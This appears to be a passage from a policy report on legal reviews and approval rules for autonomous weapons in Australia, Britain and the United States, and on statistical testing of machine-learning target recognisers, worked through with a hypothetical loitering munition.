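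Some of the evidence comes from testing the weapon's functions in hypothetical scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. Testers would find the munition's main weakness if they included a scenario with farm machinery in snow. Legal officers need help from other specialists to write realistic scenarios and interpret the results.

The hardest decision is what standard of performance to require, and Copeland gives no figure for it. Two legal officers could follow the same steps, accept the same trial results and still disagree about whether a 4% chance of hitting a tractor first is tolerable. The guide may be more specific, but it is internal. Copeland said Australia would trial the functional review over the following 12 to 24 months, a period that ended no later than March 2026. That month, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of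 Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) committed the department to lawful use and "proportionate controls", which is much less specific than Copeland's list.

Australian critics doubt that legal reviews are a sufficient safeguard. An article in The Strategist argues that the country lacks sufficient safeguards for autonomous weapons, and that its government appears to regard Article 36 reviews as enough to ensure compliance with humanitarian law. The functional review addresses part of this criticism by bringing targeting rules into the process, but it gives outsiders no way to check how well a particular weapon performed.

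### Britain's reviews and its definition of autonomy

Britain began formal reviews when it ratified the Protocol in 1998. Army, navy and air force lawyers now conduct them at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a satellite office of the Ministry of Defence. The ministry published an account of the process in 2016 and later issued JSP 936, its rules for dependable AI in defence. Those rules cover military AI in general, so the munition's recogniser would be subject to them as well as to the weapons review.

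According to the compendium, British lawyers review every new weapon and any existing weapon modified for a different use. They consider the design and the intended use together. If the army had bought the munition with confirmation mode only and the maker then added search mode, the case for another review would be strong, even though the airframe and warhead were the same. The lawyers can consult the companies that design and build the equipment, and the ministry can run independent tests to check the companies' claims.

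The duty to review a weapon does not depend on calling it autonomous. This is useful because Britain has used that word very narrowly. A 2011 doctrine note reserved it for systems with a human level of understanding of their situation, and described them as in effect "self-aware". It classed anything that logically followed a set of rules or instructions as automated. Boulanin points out that no existing weapon met this definition, while several met the American one. Under the 2011 wording, a British minister could truthfully have said that the country had no autonomous weapons even while its soldiers were launching the example munition in search mode.

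### China and Russia

China and Russia are both party to the Protocol, so Article 36 binds them. Neither took part in SIPRI's 2015 seminar or appears in its 2017 compendium. Griffiths wrote in 2019 that Australia and New Zealand were the only Asia-Pacific states on record as conducting reviews, which implies that China was not on record as doing so.

This is weak evidence about what happens inside either defence ministry. SIPRI's compendium covered nine countries, and a government that reviews weapons in secret may not want to answer a questionnaire. But these sources do not identify a reviewing body, a procedure or a finding in either country. They do not show whether a lawyer has ever examined Russia's V2U drone, or what test results any such lawyer saw.

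### What governments release

Governments are much more willing to publish procedures than findings, and they release some procedures only in part. The Australian rule cited above appears on a released page from which officials removed nearly everything else. They marked the missing parts "irrelevant" to the request, so those parts are not necessarily secret. The remaining text contains no finding about any weapon. It requires staff to involve the department's lawyers at all formal decision points, and it requires a legal review of new or materially modified weapons before they enter service.

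Access to individual reviews varies by country. The United States classifies its review records, although it can share some information when it exports a weapon. Belgium does not classify its reviews, but only officials with a need to know can read them. In Sweden, the principle of public access lets anyone ask for the decisions of its review delegation and for unclassified official documents. New Zealand's records may be available on request under its Official Information Act. In both Sweden and New Zealand, the useful parts of a review of a machine-learning weapon could still be withheld.

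Belgium has disclosed one example of how test evidence shaped its legal advice. It concerned non-lethal projectiles, which injure by impact. Specialists at the Royal Military Academy fired them at stand-ins for the human body and used numerical models to estimate the effects. The review commission used these studies to suggest lawful ways of using the weapons and to recommend guidelines for users, including safety distances. Distance matters because a projectile generally does less damage as it slows down. No single measurement would be enough to set a similar guideline for the munition's recogniser, whose errors may depend on snow, camouflage, the angle of view and combinations of these.

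The Dutch have disclosed that by 2017 their commission had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions or restrictions, and that in 2015 it extensively modified one earlier opinion. These statements suggest that the reviews affect how troops use weapons, but they do not show whether the conditions were demanding or routine.

The number of outright rejections may be a poor measure of a review's influence. Dutch reviewers warn the requesting service early if a finding is likely to be negative, so that it can withdraw the request or propose another weapon. A withdrawn request leaves no formal rejection. This partly answers the complaint by the campaign group Article 36 that there was a lack of evidence that reviews had stopped problematic weapons. It also makes the complaint hard to settle, because an effective process and a permissive one could both report almost no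 rejections.

### Reasons for secrecy

The usual reasons for withholding reviews are national security and commercial confidentiality. Dutch officials restrict access because the opinions contain operational information and sometimes manufacturers' data. The security argument is strong where nearly every approval has conditions, since the conditions point to a weapon's weaknesses.

Boulanin adds that states may also avoid sharing their test results because they fear liability, a less respectable motive. A government that had published a 15% error rate for tractors in snow would find it harder to call a later attack on a tractor unforeseeable. The fear is understandable, but it gives the government the most reason to hide the results that would matter to a victim's family or a court.

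Secrecy also makes careful and careless reviews look alike from outside. Suppose two countries each announce that the same munition has passed its legal review. In one, engineers and lawyers compared summer and winter trials and restricted the munition's search mode. In the other, an official read the manufacturer's brochure and found no treaty that banned the weapon. Boulanin notes that these reviews are not subject to any international oversight, so no outside body would routinely compare the two files. A published procedure helps a little because it shows which experts should have taken part, but it cannot show whether they saw the winter results.

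Without naming a weapon, governments could release more figures like the Dutch ones, such as the number of reviews each year and the share that relied on independent tests. Countries that conduct few reviews would have to be careful even with these. Sweden was conducting only two or three a year in 2017, and anyone who knew what its forces had bought could probably guess which weapon the restrictions applied to.

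## The United States approval process for autonomous weapons

The United States classifies its legal reviews of weapons, but it has published the rules for a further decision on whether the armed forces should build and field an autonomous weapon. Directive 3000.09 gives that decision to a few senior officials and lists what they must check. The rules are detailed enough to apply to the example munition step by step, although very little is known about how officials have used them.

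### Which weapons need senior review

The Department of Defense requires senior review of autonomous weapons, including those that also have a semi-autonomous mode. The army therefore could not avoid a review of the munition by promising that its soldiers would mostly use confirmation mode. The department exempts the four kinds of weapons below from senior review, but not from testing or legal review.

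| Exempt weapon | Conditions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | No mode in which it is meant to work autonomously | The munition, if it had confirmation mode only |
| Local defence of bases with people in them, or of crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft | An operator supervises, the targets are materiel, and the attack is too fast or too large to handle one target at a time | A Patriot battery in automatic mode, protecting an air base from missiles |
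| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | An operator supervises, and the targets are materiel | A gun on an uncrewed ship that shoots down incoming drones |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon | The targets are materiel | A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link |

Materiel means equipment, not people. An automatic gun that fired at soldiers storming a base would need senior review even if an operator were watching it. The munition would also need senior review, because in search mode it seeks out vehicles and attacks them with explosives, and is not defending anything.

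The army might still argue that some uses of search mode are semi-autonomous. The directive counts missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only targets an operator chose. If a scout watches three tanks drive into a small wood, and two minutes later a soldier launches the munition with a search area drawn tightly around the trees, that is much like firing such a missile. But if the munition has an hour to search a box ten kilometres wide, the same software is clearly selecting its own targets.

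If its rules allowed only tight boxes, the army might therefore record the munition as exempt. Commanders who wanted a wider box would then need specific approval, because the directive forbids them to use or modify a weapon in ways that fall outside its exemption. Whether the munition is exempt depends largely on how the army describes its intended use before any senior official reviews it.

The armed services and defence agencies are responsible for submitting weapons for review. A working group of officials can advise them on whether a weapon needs review, but only if they ask. Department guidance is supposed to require a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. An outsider could learn a lot from those records, but the directive does not provide for their release.

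The directive excludes mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and some software. If the army ran the munition's recogniser on a laptop for artillery crews, the recogniser might not have to go through the approval process at all. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is now a weapon system in its own right, and that the definitions should change to reflect this. Just Security prefers updating the existing definitions to overhauling them.

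### Two approvals

The munition needs approval twice, first before formal development and again before fielding, which means operational use, not tests, exercises or experiments. Three officials must agree each time, so any one of them can stop the weapon. For the largest programmes, formal development begins at Milestone B, when the Department commits to full engineering work, and for others it begins after a preliminary design review. The maker could therefore have flown prototypes with an early recogniser before any senior official saw the plans.

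| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its displays, doctrine and training allow this |
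| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes in the environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests that include enemy action | Tests have assessed the weapon in such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following the Department's ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
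| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

To approve development, officials must also verify that the munition is designed to finish its attacks within the time and area its operator intends, and to break off or seek new instructions if it cannot. Under jamming it cannot seek instructions, but disarming its warhead and crashing when time runs out would count as breaking off. Officials must also verify that the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", such as tractors and ambulances. At this stage they could tell the maker to collect more images of farm machinery in snow, or to drop search mode. Both changes would cost far more once the recogniser was finished.

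The directive requires one review before the Department develops a weapon and another before it fields the weapon, which suggests that a finished commercial product needs only the second. If so, senior officials would first see the weapon after its maker had chosen the training data and the threshold.

The rules set strict requirements for how to test the munition but no score it must reach. The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing priorities that include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, so the Department apparently considered such thresholds unfinished in 2023. The three officials would have to decide for themselves whether to accept a 4% chance that the munition's first attack in dry summer weather would hit a tractor.

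The working group supports the three officials in both reviews. Its members come from the under secretaries' offices, the Joint Staff, the general counsel's office, the digital and AI office, and the office of the operational test director, so lawyers and testers can question each other about the same weapon. The test director's office judges whether trials were realistic enough, but the director is not one of the approving officials. Members must be government employees or serving military personnel, so an outside scientist cannot join.

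### The legal review

The munition would need a legal review even if it had only confirmation mode. The armed services must arrange one for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify, and the review must cover all applicable domestic and international law, especially the law of war. For weapons in senior review, the lawyers coordinate with the Department's general counsel.

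The duty to review the legality of weapons comes from Department of Defense policy, not from Article 36. Directive 3000.09 relies on separate directives for acquisition, the law of war programme and non-lethal weapons.

Read literally, the checklist requires senior officials to verify that the lawyers have completed their review, not that the lawyers approved the weapon. An unfavourable opinion should still stop the munition, since another paragraph requires the services to support only weapons consistent with applicable law. A conditional opinion could cause more trouble. If the lawyers approved search mode only for dry, open country, that limit would have to reach soldiers through doctrine and training. The senior officials check doctrine and training before fielding, but they would notice a missing limit only if they compared both with the legal opinion.

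### What the directive allows

The Congressional Research Service says US policy does not ban lethal autonomous weapons, although several news reports have described it as a ban. When the current version of the policy came out, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", not a human in the loop. A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The directive would allow officials to decide that a soldier exercises enough judgment by drawing the search area, setting the time limit and checking the ground for farms. It would also allow them to decide that this is too little for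 a populated valley.

The standard of "acceptable levels" for unintended engagements is just as open to interpretation. The directive adds that this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. Some such qualification is necessary, because a munition that never attacks would be useless. But the standard ties the acceptable error rate to the mission, so an army about to lose a city might accept a rate that it would reject on a quiet border.

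Unintended engagements are also a narrower category than civilian harm. The category includes a munition mistaking a tractor for a tank and destroying it. But if the munition destroys a real tank and kills a family in the next car, the strike counts only if the harm goes beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. A weapon could therefore have a very low rate of unintended engagements in trials and still kill many civilians in a town.

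Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the Department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. That criticism is fair if the aim is to keep certain weapons out of use, because a process without fixed limits cannot guarantee that. It is less persuasive as a criticism of the process itself, because the checks are specific enough to expose the munition's problem with tractors if officials carry them out properly.

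### The waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy defence secretary may waive senior review at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver can last. Congress now requires the Department to notify it of waivers.

The waiver power covers only the requirement for senior approval and the checks that go with it. The sections that require testing and legal review stay in force. In a sudden war, the army could field search mode without the three signatures, but it would lose the only step at which officials from outside the army compare the trials, the legal opinion and the planned use. Haste would probably also make the army more likely to have skipped the winter trials.

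### What the public knows about its use

In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, US officials said that no weapon had required senior review. By 2023, the Pentagon was refusing to discuss the subject, DefenseScoop reported. As of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. There appears to be no public record of any specific weapon passing, failing or bypassing the review.

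The 2019 statement is hard to interpret. Perhaps every American weapon up to then was semi-autonomous or defensive. Developers may also have left autonomous modes out of their designs to avoid the review, in which case the directive restrained them without officials refusing anything. Less reassuringly, some programmes may have read "specific target group" broadly and classed their weapons as exempt. Any of these would explain the count of zero, and outsiders do not know whether it has changed since.

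In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates the government for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, which a 2021 memo set out, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their projects after deployment.

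The last answer matters under Directive 3000.09, which makes monitoring a condition of fielding a weapon that needs senior review. If the munition's managers gave that answer at the second approval, the officials should reject the weapon. The survey suggests that some teams would arrive at a senior review with incomplete files, but it does not show that anyone broke the directive. It covered ten of more than 300 projects, not all of them weapons, and some were at an early stage.

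### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, set a September 3 deadline for an updated directive. The memorandum says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It tells national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The White House also ordered them to test AI systems rigorously and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

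The memorandum's only sentence about the directive requires an update that takes account of fast-changing AI, ensures "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and fits the general policy on speed and assurance. It does not mention senior review, so a defence secretary could keep, shorten or replace that review and plausibly claim to have followed the order.

Much will also depend on how officials apply the memorandum's definition of controllability, which is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Operators can do neither while a munition is searching under jamming, so search mode fails if each munition in flight has to be controllable. It might pass if the definition applies to the weapon programme as a whole, because engineers could study the results of earlier attacks and correct the recogniser before the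 next launch.

The 2023 text appears to remain in force, since the Department has not published a replacement and an order to update a directive does not cancel it. The memorandum also provided for a classified annex, due by the same September deadline, so part of the new policy may stay secret even after the Department publishes the new directive.

The Pentagon is meanwhile planning to field more of these weapons. On September 30, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the armed forces. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin initial operations. According to the memo, officials plan to consult Congress about giving the command its own acquisition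 powers. None of the milestones that Vincent reports concerns Directive 3000.09.

The directive may need to change to account for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. The 2023 text applies to all combatant commands, but it makes the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for submitting weapons for review. If the new command began buying munitions itself, it would still need approval for search mode, but the directive would not clearly identify who had to request it.

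### The Senate's draft law

Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. The draft would write the existing senior review into law and add criteria for testing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The defence secretary can change a directive without a vote, but could not remove a review required by law.

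The committee's draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Most of the text on autonomy follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that the draft also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that people keep authority over lethal force.

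The draft is more specific about human judgment than the directive is. Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene in or end an attack, and would need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control. They would also have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

These requirements could be a serious obstacle to search mode, which the maker added for places where the radio does not work. A lenient official might conclude that the munition allows supervision because it has a radio, even if the enemy is jamming it. A strict one would ask whether an operator could stop the attack in the conditions for which the army bought the weapon. Keeping records would also be hard, because the munition destroys itself when it attacks. It would have to transmit its images and scores before impact, which jamming would prevent,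 or carry a recorder that someone could recover intact after the explosion.

The committee also wants a repository of incidents, including system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A near miss might be an operator cancelling an attack on a tractor at the last moment. Such cases could reveal faults that the trials did not find, before those faults killed anyone. The repository would help testers most, and the public would benefit only if the Department released figures or summaries.

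The draft would flatly prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, whereas the directive contains no flat prohibition.

The bill does not appear to have become law by early December. A July 14 Senate motion to end debate on whether to take it up failed 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and a new motion followed on July 27, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784*. Allison McManus was still urging Congress on October 22 to add AI guardrails to the bill, in the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a November summary of the spending bill, still cited the policy bill by its Senate number.

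According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House has a separate bill, H.R. 8800. The Senate's provisions could therefore change or disappear in negotiations between the chambers. If Congress does not pass a final version before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to start again.

### Whether approval should be faster

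Hegseth argued for speed in a January 2026 speech at SpaceX. He called staffing and committee cycles that last months or years unacceptable, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Autonomous weapons could be especially useful where an enemy has cut communications, and US officials have said the United States may have to develop them if competitors do. If an army had to wait three years for search mode, an opponent might have it first.

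There is also a humanitarian argument against slow approval. The US government argued in a March 2018 paper that automated target selection could make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. If that is true of a particular weapon, delaying it leaves troops with something worse, such as unguided artillery. Slow approval can also keep a known fault in service. If the munition's maker retrained the recogniser to stop confusing tractors with tanks, and the change was large enough to need a new senior review, soldiers would have to keep the old version, or do without search mode, until officials approved the new one.

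Senator Ruben Gallego's objections concern American troops and alliances as well as civilians. In his letter of June 12, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire or to deaths in countries that host American forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then withdraw permission for bases or overflights. Adversaries would have a reason to cause such incidents, for example by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking an ally's vehicles. Gallego asked whether the Department had assessed this danger and whether the group developing autonomous weapons had its own staff for preventing civilian harm.

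Doubts about reliability also led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. The Pentagon wanted AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions. NSPM-11 has since ordered agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on.

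The dispute has little direct bearing on weapons like the example munition. Amodei was talking about large general-purpose models, which no American autonomous weapon is publicly known to contain. A small recogniser trained on vehicles needs its own tests. But if suppliers cannot set limits by contract, the Department's own review becomes more important. "Any lawful use" is a weaker standard than the directive's, because a weapon could be lawful in some conditions and still fail the directive's checks on training, monitoring or human judgment.

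There is little public evidence that senior review delays these weapons. If no weapon had required review by 2019, it had delayed none by then, although it may have discouraged some designs. The Department has not published how long a review takes, and it can already waive review in emergencies. Staff shortages may cause more delay. The Pentagon office that helps teach its AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to NPR, and officials told the GAO that better access to such expertise would help them.

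The Department could speed up reviews by hiring those people and bringing in the working group while a design is still easy to change. Cancelling the munition's winter trials would also save time, but the three officials would then approve search mode without learning about the tractors.

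## How tests establish that a learned weapon is predictable

Engineers have to infer a recogniser's behaviour from samples, and much of the skill in testing lies in choosing what to sample. For example, winter trials reveal the munition's trouble with farm machinery only if testers include farm machinery in the snow scenes.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the binding rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, even those in the most secret special-access programmes. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, as they did for the munition's recogniser. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) until test procedures for them mature. For developmental testing, the department gives advice in two guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial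 Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025).

### Stating the conditions of use

Testers start by writing down where, when and against what soldiers will use the weapon. This is fairly easy for an aircraft. Engineers specify a range of heights, speeds and weather, and the aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly within that range. They can use physics to predict where it will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that for most machine-learning systems, no theory predicts where abrupt changes will occur. They can occur anywhere within the stated conditions, not just at the edges.

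The number of conditions is also a problem. If the testers vary only six things for the munition (season, terrain, weather, light, height and type of vehicle), with four settings for each, there are 4,096 combinations. The Department of Defense puts the total for an autonomous system in the billions to trillions when background clutter, enemy tactics and friendly forces are included.

Combinatorial testing, one of the methods the operational manual names, reduces the number of combinations testers have to try. Its simplest form includes every pair of settings in at least one trial. For the munition's six factors, a couple of dozen well-chosen combinations would be enough. If testers repeated each combination often enough, they would find a fault that depends only on snow and a tractor, but they could easily miss one that also depends on a low sun and a particular height.

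A list of conditions can be wrong from the start or become wrong later. American engineers designed the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb for static targets such as buildings, and aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. The Department of Defense expects troops to use autonomous weapons in ways they weren't designed for too, but these weapons will have no crew on board to notice when a new use is going badly.

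A contract's payment terms can make a weapon worse before anyone tests it. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical-attack detector whose maker is paid for ensuring that it never misses an attack. The maker will train the detector to raise the alarm at almost anything, and troops may find it unusable. Similarly, if the army paid the munition's maker only for the share of tanks the munition found, the maker would have a reason to lower the threshold for identifying a tank, and the munition would mistake more tractors for tanks.

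### Images the recogniser has not seen

In the cheapest test, developers typically keep 10% to 30% of their stored images out of training, then count the recogniser's errors on them. This works only once with the same images, because developers who keep adjusting the recogniser and rechecking its score gradually fit it to those images as well.

The Department of Defense therefore requires another, independent test set, which the testers withhold from the developers. It must share no images with the other sets, and it must include both familiar examples and examples unlike the training data. For the munition, it might contain images of snow-covered farm machinery from a country the developers never photographed.

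A training set and a test set can have no image in common and still be nearly the same. A drone filming one tank at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 images a minute, most of them almost identical. If a program splits those frames randomly between the two sets, a high test score shows little except that the recogniser can find that tank in that place on that day. It is safer to split the data by vehicle, place and day.

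The choice of score matters too. Recall is the share of real targets that the recogniser finds, and precision is the share of its detections that are real targets. Accuracy is the share of all its answers that are right, and it can be nearly meaningless when targets are rare.

Suppose the munition's camera passes over 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The recogniser finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else:

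| | Flagged as a target | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 targets | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 other objects | 99 | 9,801 |

Slightly more than half of the detections are false, even though the recogniser's accuracy is 98.96%. A recogniser that never flagged anything would be slightly more accurate, at 99%, but useless. If the munition met these objects in random order in search mode, its first attack would be more likely to hit a non-target than a target.

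Test sets often contain a much higher proportion of targets than a battlefield does, because developers need plenty of examples. On a set with 5,000 targets and 5,000 other objects, a recogniser that detects 95% of targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects would produce 4,750 true detections and 50 false ones, a precision of 99%. A commander who expected the same precision in the field would get 49% if only 100 of 10,000 objects there were targets, even if the test was conducted honestly. To reach 95% in the field, the developers would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to about 0.05% without missing any more targets.

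### Simulation

Engineers can simulate villages, tanks and snowfall and run the recogniser through them faster than real time. They can also program the computer to search for failures. It might start with a tractor that scores just below the threshold for a tank, change the sun, the snow or the camera angle, keep any change that raises the score, and repeat until the recogniser classifies the tractor as a tank.

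This kind of search makes up for a weakness in ordinary experiments, where testers usually pick a spread of settings and assume that the results in between will follow the pattern. If an artillery shell flies as expected at 0 and 20 degrees Celsius, it will probably do so at 10. But a recogniser that ignores a tractor on bare ground and under 20 centimetres of snow might still accept it as a target at 10 centimetres, where the snow hides only some of its features. The Department of Defense says conventional designed experiments tend to overestimate how predictable machine-learning systems are, and advises testers to assess worst-case performance separately from the average.

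Simulated snow may not test a recogniser as real snow would, because recognisers can respond to patterns in an image that people would never notice, including some that exist only in computer graphics. A simulated test may therefore produce failures that would never happen outdoors and, more worryingly, hide some that would. If the developers also trained the recogniser on pictures from the same graphics software, the test will have the same gaps as the training data.

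Engineers call the difference between simulated and real results the reality gap, and they look for it by repeating some simulated cases with real equipment. When the results disagree, they correct the simulation and run it again. This check works only where they have live results. Testers will most want to use simulation where they have no live data and the system's behaviour may be highly nonlinear, but the Department of Defense concedes in a footnote that the available methods cannot validate a simulation for those conditions.

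Testers have to rely on simulation to some extent. The Pentagon's independent operational test office, DOT&E, argues in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible, and that engineers must keep checking simulations against physical tests.

### The weapon's own processor

Up to this point the recogniser may have run on a large workstation. The munition has a small processor with limited power and cooling. Developers often compress a model to fit such hardware, and compression can change the model's outputs. The Department of Defense tells operational testers to consider this effect.

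In processor-in-the-loop testing, engineers run the software on the actual flight computer and feed it simulated camera images in real time to check whether decisions arrive soon enough. A hot processor might slow from 20 images a second to five, for example, so the munition would process fewer images of a tractor before it has to decide whether to strike. Testers can then fly the real munition against simulated targets, which adds vibration and wind, but the images are still simulated.

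This is also a good stage to test a runtime monitor, a separate program that overrides the main software when that software is about to do something unsafe. In its September 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense wrote that a validated monitor reduces the strength of the evidence needed to certify the rest of the system. In its guidebook from February of that year, however, the department stressed that a monitor adds new ways to fail, and that testers must show it can detect when the learned model is untrustworthy.

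Which advice is better depends on what the monitor has to do. Engineers can quite thoroughly test a monitor that stops the munition from attacking outside its search area, because it only compares a position with a boundary, although jamming could corrupt the position. A monitor that disables search mode when the ground "looks unfamiliar" has to judge images, so it may need as much testing as the recogniser.

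### How many live trials are enough

In live trials, the munition flies over real vehicles without a warhead, and testers record what it would have attacked. These trials provide the most realistic evidence so far but are also the most expensive, so it matters how much a given number of flights can prove.

Suppose the munition behaves correctly with probability R on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n correct results in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or R^n. To claim reliability of at least R with confidence C, testers need enough successes that a munition at or below R would have had a chance of no more than 1 − C of producing them. Setting R^n equal to 1 − C and solving gives

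n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole trial. For 95% confidence the numbers are:

| Reliability to show | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Raising the required reliability by one nine, for example from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as many trials. Testers must set the number of trials in advance, because if they stop once the results look good, the real confidence is lower than the value the formula gives.

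A test that allows no errors is hard for even a good weapon to pass. In the earlier example, the recogniser accepted 0.5% of tractors in dry summer weather. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, testers would need 598 encounters with tractors without an error. A recogniser with a true rate of 0.1%, a fifth of the limit, would make at least one error in about 45% of such tests. A programme manager short of time will be tempted to explain away a single error, perhaps by blaming an unusual tractor.

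The formula also assumes independent trials, which range trials rarely are. A test range might have ten tractors and fly the munition over each one 30 times, giving 300 results. But a munition that ignores a tractor on the first pass will probably ignore it on the next 29. Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. With m at 30 and ρ at 0.5, the 300 passes are equivalent to about 19 independent ones. Nineteen successes support a claim of about 85% reliability, while 300 independent successes would support 99%.

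Testers would therefore learn much more from 200 different tractors on one pass each than from 10 tractors on 30 passes. The Department of Defense likewise notes that repeating a test under identical conditions shows some of the system's variability but little about its behavior in the other conditions where it could operate.

Testers cannot always repeat a trial exactly. A munition may select a tractor as a target at 9:40 and ignore it at 9:50, after the shadows have moved. The Department of Defense describes this as practical irreproducibility, since tiny changes in the input can reverse a model's output. Testers should still count errors that they cannot reproduce.

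### When the battlefield differs from the tests

Test statistics cover only the conditions that the testers sampled, and a weapon may be used in different ones, a problem called distribution shift. For example, trials on a summer range cannot establish how a munition behaves in snow, however many are run.

Accuracy can fall sharply even when nobody is trying to deceive the software. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a standard model to sort satellite images into 62 categories of building and land use, using images taken before 2013. It was right about 60% of the time on other images from those years. On images from 2016 onwards, it was right 53% of the time overall but only 32% of the time for places in Africa. These were civilian sites and the model is old, so the percentages can't be used to estimate a current weapon's accuracy. But the experiment shows that an average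 can hide a region where a model is much less accurate.

A US Air Force experiment came closer to the munition's task. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021, in Defense One) reports that developers trained an experimental recogniser on images of a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When testers gave it images of several missiles from almost directly above, it was right perhaps 25% of the time, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, while its confidence scores suggested about 90%. Simpson gave no trial count, so 25% is a rough figure. The gap still matters because the munition's threshold relies on the recogniser's score, and raising the threshold gives little protection if the recogniser is most confident when it is wrong.

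A weapon's inputs keep changing after it is fielded, as farmers buy new machines and armies repaint their vehicles. The Department of Defense suggests detecting this drift by comparing recent inputs with the training and test data. This requires equipment to record the inputs, and a munition's recordings would have to survive the attack. If engineers then retrain the recogniser to correct for the drift, they have a different model and need to decide how much of the old test record still applies.

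### An opponent who adapts

In operational testing, soldiers use the munition on realistic missions against a team playing the enemy. Testers measure whether the unit completes its mission, what it attacks by mistake and how well the crew supervises the weapon. The crew's supervision also needs separate tests.

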